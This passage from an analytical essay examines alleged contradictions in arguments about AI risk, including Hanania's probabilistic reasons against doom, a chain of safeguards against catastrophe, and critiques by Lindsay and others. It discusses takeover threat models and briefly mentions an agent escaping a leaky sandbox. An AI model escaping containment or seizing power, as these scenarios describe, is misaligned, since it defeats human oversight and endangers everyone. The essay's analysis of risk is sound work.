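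The critic Newton discussed most, the psychologist Gary Marcus, belongs partly to both camps. Marcus called AI "wildly overhyped" and thought the current approach would stop producing progress. He also wanted a dedicated regulator, warned that nobody could guarantee that a given system would be honest or harmless, and told Newton that AI would definitely improve, perhaps by other means. These views do not contradict one another. Newton wrote that both camps agree AI could go very badly.

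The usual way to reconcile "it does not work" with "it is dangerous" is to say that unreliable systems do harm because people use them anyway. If a hospital relies on a program that often misses heart attacks, patients die because the program is bad. Mitchell traced a version of this worry to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who warned in the 1960s and 1970s that people would trust such systems too much and hand over control to them. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* makes the related argument that AI companies can do damage by pursuing superintelligence even if they never reach it.

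The reply works for harms that come from errors but not for harms that require the system to be good at something. Newton's example was the use of generative AI in attacks on critical infrastructure. Amazon's chief security officer told the Wall Street Journal that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. A critic who says that AI can do nothing useful can't also blame it for making attackers more effective. The Hugging Face break-in raises the same difficulty, because a leaky sandbox lets an agent out but doesn't give it the ability to hack. Extinction risk from AI mostly involves competence of this kind, so the argument from unreliability has little bearing on it either way.

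*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, has drawn the more specific charge of claiming that AI replaces workers without raising productivity. These claims would be inconsistent if output stayed the same, because a firm that replaced half its workers with a machine would then double its productivity, or output per hour of work. But output may fall. Suppose ten employees each settle ten complaints an hour, and the firm replaces five of them with a chatbot that settles none. The firm now settles 50 complaints an hour instead of 100, so five people have lost their jobs to AI and output per worker is still ten. The charge would succeed only against someone who also said that the chatbot did the work as well as the people it replaced.

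### Whether a group's contradictions belong to anyone in it

Suppose that fifty skeptics think human-level AI is centuries away and another fifty think it is near and controllable. None of the hundred has contradicted himself, though the two views are incompatible and a critic who reads both may well feel that skeptics will say anything. Allies who never argue with each other can be hiding a contradiction, as with the defenders of Mao, but LeCun and Mitchell disagreed in public. To show that individual skeptics contradict themselves, a critic needs evidence that the same people hold both views.

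Psychologists have looked for such evidence in another field, conspiracy theories. For *Dead and Alive* (2012), Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton asked 137 people how far they agreed with various theories about the death of Princess Diana. The more they believed that she had faked her death, the more they believed that someone had murdered her. In a second study, with 102 people, those who more strongly believed that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound also more strongly believed that he was still alive. The researchers proposed that both theories appeal to people who think the authorities are covering something up.

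Many readers took this to mean that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Just Dead, Not Alive* that the positive correlation instead came largely from people who believed neither theory.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A hundred people rate two theories about Diana from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Eighty of them rate both theories 1. Ten rate the murder theory 5 and the faked-death theory 2, and the last ten do the reverse. Nobody thinks both theories are probably true, but the ratings still have a positive correlation of about 0.38, because the twenty who doubt the official account rate each theory higher than the other eighty do. Among those twenty alone, the correlation is −1, so the more they believe one theory, the less they believe the other.

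The same statistical problem could arise in a survey about AI, although neither study is about AI and skeptics about AI risk are not conspiracy theorists. People who worry about AI would tend to reject both "human-level AI is out of reach" and "human-level AI is close but easy to control". Their answers could produce a positive correlation even if every skeptic accepted only one of the two claims. A fair test would count the people who agree with both.

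*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a British poll that comes a little closer. Among respondents who put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, 61% said that civilization would be destroyed before then, 35% that AI would not want to defeat humanity, and 34% that it would not be able to. The figures add up to 130%, so some people must have given more than one reason. But the reasons can all be true together, and none requires human-level AI to be both near and out of reach.

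## Skeptics who add up many reasons, and the charge turned against AI warnings

A skeptic who gives several reasons for calm need not be sure of any of them. An AI catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, and if one of them goes right, there may be no catastrophe. Richard Hanania builds his case against AI "doomers" on this point in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. He imagines ten arguments against them, each with only a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are false is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one is true is about 89%.

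Hanania then lists eight actual reasons, with probabilities that he says he made up:

- Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns, so a super-AI would not have much of an advantage (25%).
- Alignment, or getting AI to do what people want, turns out to be fairly easy (30%).
- AI will seek power only if someone programs it to (25%).
- AI will simply be benevolent, perhaps because reason and morality go together (10%).
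- AI will find it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around (10%).
- Several super-AIs will keep one another in check (10%).
- AI research will stagnate indefinitely, perhaps for lack of training data (35%).
- People are mistaken about what intelligence is, and there are only separate abilities for separate domains (35%).

Hanania multiplies the chances that each of his eight reasons is false (0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 and so on) and gets 12%, which leaves an 88% chance that the doomers are wrong. This is a hedged argument, not kettle logic, because he thinks each reason is more likely false than true and asserts only that at least one is probably true.

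### Whether the reasons are independent

The multiplication is correct only if the reasons are independent, meaning that finding one false leaves the others as likely as before. Hanania admits that they may not be. He suspects that the third is part of the second, and that the first and last are similar.

Some of the reasons may also exclude one another. Read as forecasts, the claims that super-AIs will be benevolent, will negotiate or will keep one another in check all require someone to build a super-AI, which permanent stagnation would prevent. As with the borrower's defences, a hedged argument is stronger when its reasons exclude one another than when they overlap. The table keeps Hanania's percentages and changes only how the reasons are related.

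| Relation between the eight reasons | Chance that all are false |
|---|---|
| All independent | 12% |
| The third is part of the second, and the first is part of the last | 22% |
| Stagnation excludes the three claims about what super-AIs will do | 10% |
| All overlap as much as they can | 65% |

In the last case the whole list is worth no more than its strongest reason, at 35%.

The calculation also assumes that each reason would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. That is doubtful for the sixth reason, since Hanania says rival super-AIs could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. If the reasons are independent but each, when true, has only an 80% chance of preventing catastrophe, the risk is 20%.

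Hanania expects that dividing the reasons more finely would further weaken the doomers' case, because alignment might succeed in many ways. But dividing a reason shouldn't change its total probability. If there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy, the chance that it is easy in at least one of the possible ways is also 30%. Someone who gives three of those ways a modest 15% each, and treats them as independent, raises the total to 39% without any new evidence.

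A reader commented on the post that the same method could prove the opposite, because AI might kill everyone in many ways and only one has to succeed. But the two lists describe the same futures, so their totals can't add up to more than 100%. Anyone who accepts Hanania's 88% has only 12% left for all the ways AI could kill everyone.

### A chain of safeguards

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made an estimate that does not require the reasons to be independent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who shares the book's pessimism, quotes the estimate in his reply and restates its stages in a form that Bentham's Bulldog accepted. Each percentage is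 the chance that a safeguard works if all the earlier ones have failed.

| Safeguard | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch AI misbehaving, shut it down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% |
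| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The final figure is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

Each percentage in the middle column is the chance that a safeguard works if all the earlier ones have failed, as in an "even if" argument. So their total of 230% isn't a sign of the borrower's overconfidence, though it may look like one. The chances that each safeguard is the first to work are 10%, 63%, 18.9%, 4.9% and 0.6%. These outcomes exclude one another, and their chances add up to 97.4%, which leaves 2.6% for catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog can therefore offer all five safeguards without contradicting himself.

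### The objection to long chains

His numbers may still be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warned that a person can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

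Yudkowsky found three faults in such estimates. When people imagine reaching a late stage, they don't revise their beliefs as much as they would if they had seen the earlier stages happen. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities for each stage, so every added stage lowers the final probability.

Bentham's Bulldog knew of this objection and replied that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms thinks he made all three mistakes anyway. The first could matter a good deal, because if ordinary training fails to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which is also a reason to expect less from better methods. Lowering his third figure from 70% to 40% doubles the risk to 5.2%.

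The estimate also leaves out some routes to disaster, such as a person using an obedient AI to kill or subjugate everyone else. Harms notes that Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate 8% chance. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the total risk is nearly 11%.

A chain of conditions can also make safety look unlikely. Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive each of a hundred years to survive a century of superintelligence, and who gives each year a seemingly reasonable 99% chance of survival. Multiplying those chances gives only a 37% chance of surviving the century.

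The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, so multiplication itself is not a fallacy. Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether frozen bodies could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One way to check an estimate is to split a stage in two and see whether the total changes. A stage with a 50% chance should become two stages of about 71% each, and someone who writes 50% for both has accidentally halved the total.

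### The Doom Train

Liron Shapira (2025), in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, describes another way to handle a long list of reasons. Shapira hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom by 2040 at about 50%. He pictures the argument for that view as a "Doom Train", on which each stop is a reason to reject the argument and get off. The stops include the claims that superintelligence is a long way away, that nothing could be much smarter than Einstein, that very intelligent AI would become moral, and that people will manage to align it. Anyone who rejects all the reasons to get off rides to the end, where the probability of doom is high. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, works through a version with 11 claims, while an episode listed on Metacast's *Doom Debates* is advertised as having 83 stops.

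Shapira wants guests to show what would change their minds, and he complains that many spend their time "ducking and weaving" instead. A guest who names a stop tells the other side which claim to attack. If that claim is refuted, the guest should become less confident or explain why another claim is strong enough to replace it.

But a skeptic does not have to know which reason is right. Hanania gives no single reason more than a 35% chance, so he can expect at least one to be right without being able to say which. Shapira took him through most of his list, one reason at a time, in a debate released in June 2025. It is fair to ask such a skeptic how much his overall confidence changes each time he has to give up a reason.

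Robins, then a mathematics student, rated the claims one by one and combined them into a 30.63% chance of doom. He then multiplied that by three factors: 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's doom have failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) mostly thought the risk tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments were not behaving as though they were in danger. The result was 2.76%.

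Robins called the three factors Bayes factors, which measure how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another. A Bayes factor should multiply the odds of doom, not its probability, and his figures then give 3.8%. The exercise was useful because it showed that, with either method, the 11 claims left him with a risk of almost a third and most of his reassurance came from what other people thought. Metacast lists his later debate with Shapira under the title "His P(Doom) Doubles At The End".

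### "Unlikely" and "ignore it"

Hanania ends with a 4% chance that AI ends humanity in a way people could have prevented. He starts from a 12% chance that AI ends humanity and removes the cases in which nobody could prevent it. He puts a 40% chance on there being no solution and another 40% on politics blocking one, and 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6 is about 4%. The figure is easy to misread because the other 96% includes a chance of about 8% that AI ends humanity and people can do nothing about it.

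That 4% estimate supports the conclusion that a preventable catastrophe is unlikely, but not that the risk should be ignored. Hanania thinks it is high enough that people should work on the problem, and he is glad that some do. Robins says his 2.76% estimate is "not trivially low". A 2.6% chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 208 million deaths. Bentham's Bulldog, who calls himself a "rosy optimist", thinks such a risk is outrageous and urges readers to take jobs in alignment research.

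A skeptic who concludes "ignore it" also needs a premise about what good or harm acting would do. Hanania supplies part of one. He expects AI to benefit humanity enormously if it doesn't destroy us, and he fears that frightened politicians could delay those benefits indefinitely, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. He therefore favours technical research and opposes lobbying for government control. The eight reasons don't settle which response would do more good than harm. The 40% chance he gives to political failure also depends partly on what people do, since politicians are more likely to act if people tell them that the risk matters.

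Evidence from 2026 has also weakened one of Hanania's two strongest reasons, the 35% chance that AI research stagnates indefinitely. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reported a score of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but warned that the result was noisy. It added that the figure now seemed to be doubling every three to four months, if not faster. Progress could still stop later, but if the chance of permanent stagnation falls from 35% to 5%, Hanania's 12% risk becomes 18%. The measurement doesn't directly affect his other reasons, such as the chance that AI will be benevolent.

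### Order and chaos at once

Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of contradicting themselves. Jon Lindsay, who studies security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes this charge against accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he thinks such accounts promise "order and chaos at once". His main example is the last book by the American statesman Henry Kissinger, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde.

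Lindsay connects this to the principle of explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the man both borrowed the kettle and did not borrow it. Since he borrowed it, either he borrowed it or the moon is made of cheese. But he did not borrow it, so the moon is made of cheese. Lindsay calls the principle a fallacy, but it is a valid rule in standard logic, so his criticism depends on whether the authors contradict themselves.

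The lines he quotes don't show that they do. In one pair, AI will be "a key determinant of order in the world" and is also a "destabilizing force". Something can determine the world's order by upsetting the existing one, as gunpowder did. In the next pair, leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, yet machines will kill with little uncertainty. The first claim is about what leaders know and the second is about how accurately weapons strike. A missile can land exactly where a deceived general aimed it. In the last quotation, humanity will "either" lose control of a race among many actors "or" live under a single dominant victor, so the two futures are explicitly alternatives.

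Several of Lindsay's other examples also fail to show one person making inconsistent claims. *AI 2027*, a scenario he cites, presents two alternative endings, one in which AI is wonderful and another in which it exterminates nearly everyone. Lindsay also sets Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt beside the investor Peter Thiel's warnings against regulation, but the two are opponents, and Thiel has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist. The charge would hold against someone who was nearly certain of both abundance and extinction.

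Lindsay is more convincing when he says that dreams of paradise and nightmares of apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies. That is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it does not make them inconsistent. A forecast that allows for order, chaos, anarchy and hegemony is also hard to prove wrong, which is a weakness even when its parts are consistent.

The economist Tyler Cowen alleges a different kind of inconsistency, between what people say and what they do. By Shapira's account, Cowen asks why people who expect doom are not heavily in debt or betting against the stock market. Shapira answers that neither would be rational for him. With a 50% chance of survival, a borrower may well have to repay, and a bet against the market is worth something only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the winnings. Even if Cowen were right, these people's arguments could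 still be consistent with one another.

### From a ban to a race

*AI Doomer Doublethink*, an early 2026 essay by Internet of Bugs, argues that the case for banning superintelligence turns into a case for building it. According to the essay, doomers argue that superintelligence will have aims that conflict with humanity's and that people will be unable to stop it, so governments must outlaw it. The essay adds that no ban could cover every country, and that nobody could verify one, because a secret AI project doesn't give off telltale radiation as a nuclear test does. It also adds that only a superintelligence could resist another one. From these premises it follows that "our side" must build one first and hope to control it, and the companies that were the villains in the original argument become the heroes.

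Internet of Bugs acknowledges that the doomers do not assert those extra premises, remarking that they "wisely stop" at the ban. The conclusion also conflicts with the argument's starting premise. If any superintelligence would turn on its makers, winning the race to build one would get the winners killed. To make a race look sensible, the essay has to allow that superintelligence might not be misaligned, which gives up the premise that made a ban seem urgent. Yudkowsky and Soares keep that premise, and the "anyone" in their title includes people on our side. They can consistently hold what Harms describes as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope", meaning that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence and that humanity may survive if nobody does.

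The essay's charge better fits people who use the fear of superintelligence to argue against slowing down their own company. An executive who says that nobody could control superintelligence and that his company must build it first to protect everyone is using kettle logic if he means both claims without qualification. He could avoid the contradiction by claiming, for example, that his company has a 20% chance of controlling it and its rivals only 5%, but he would then be asking the public to accept an 80% chance of failure.
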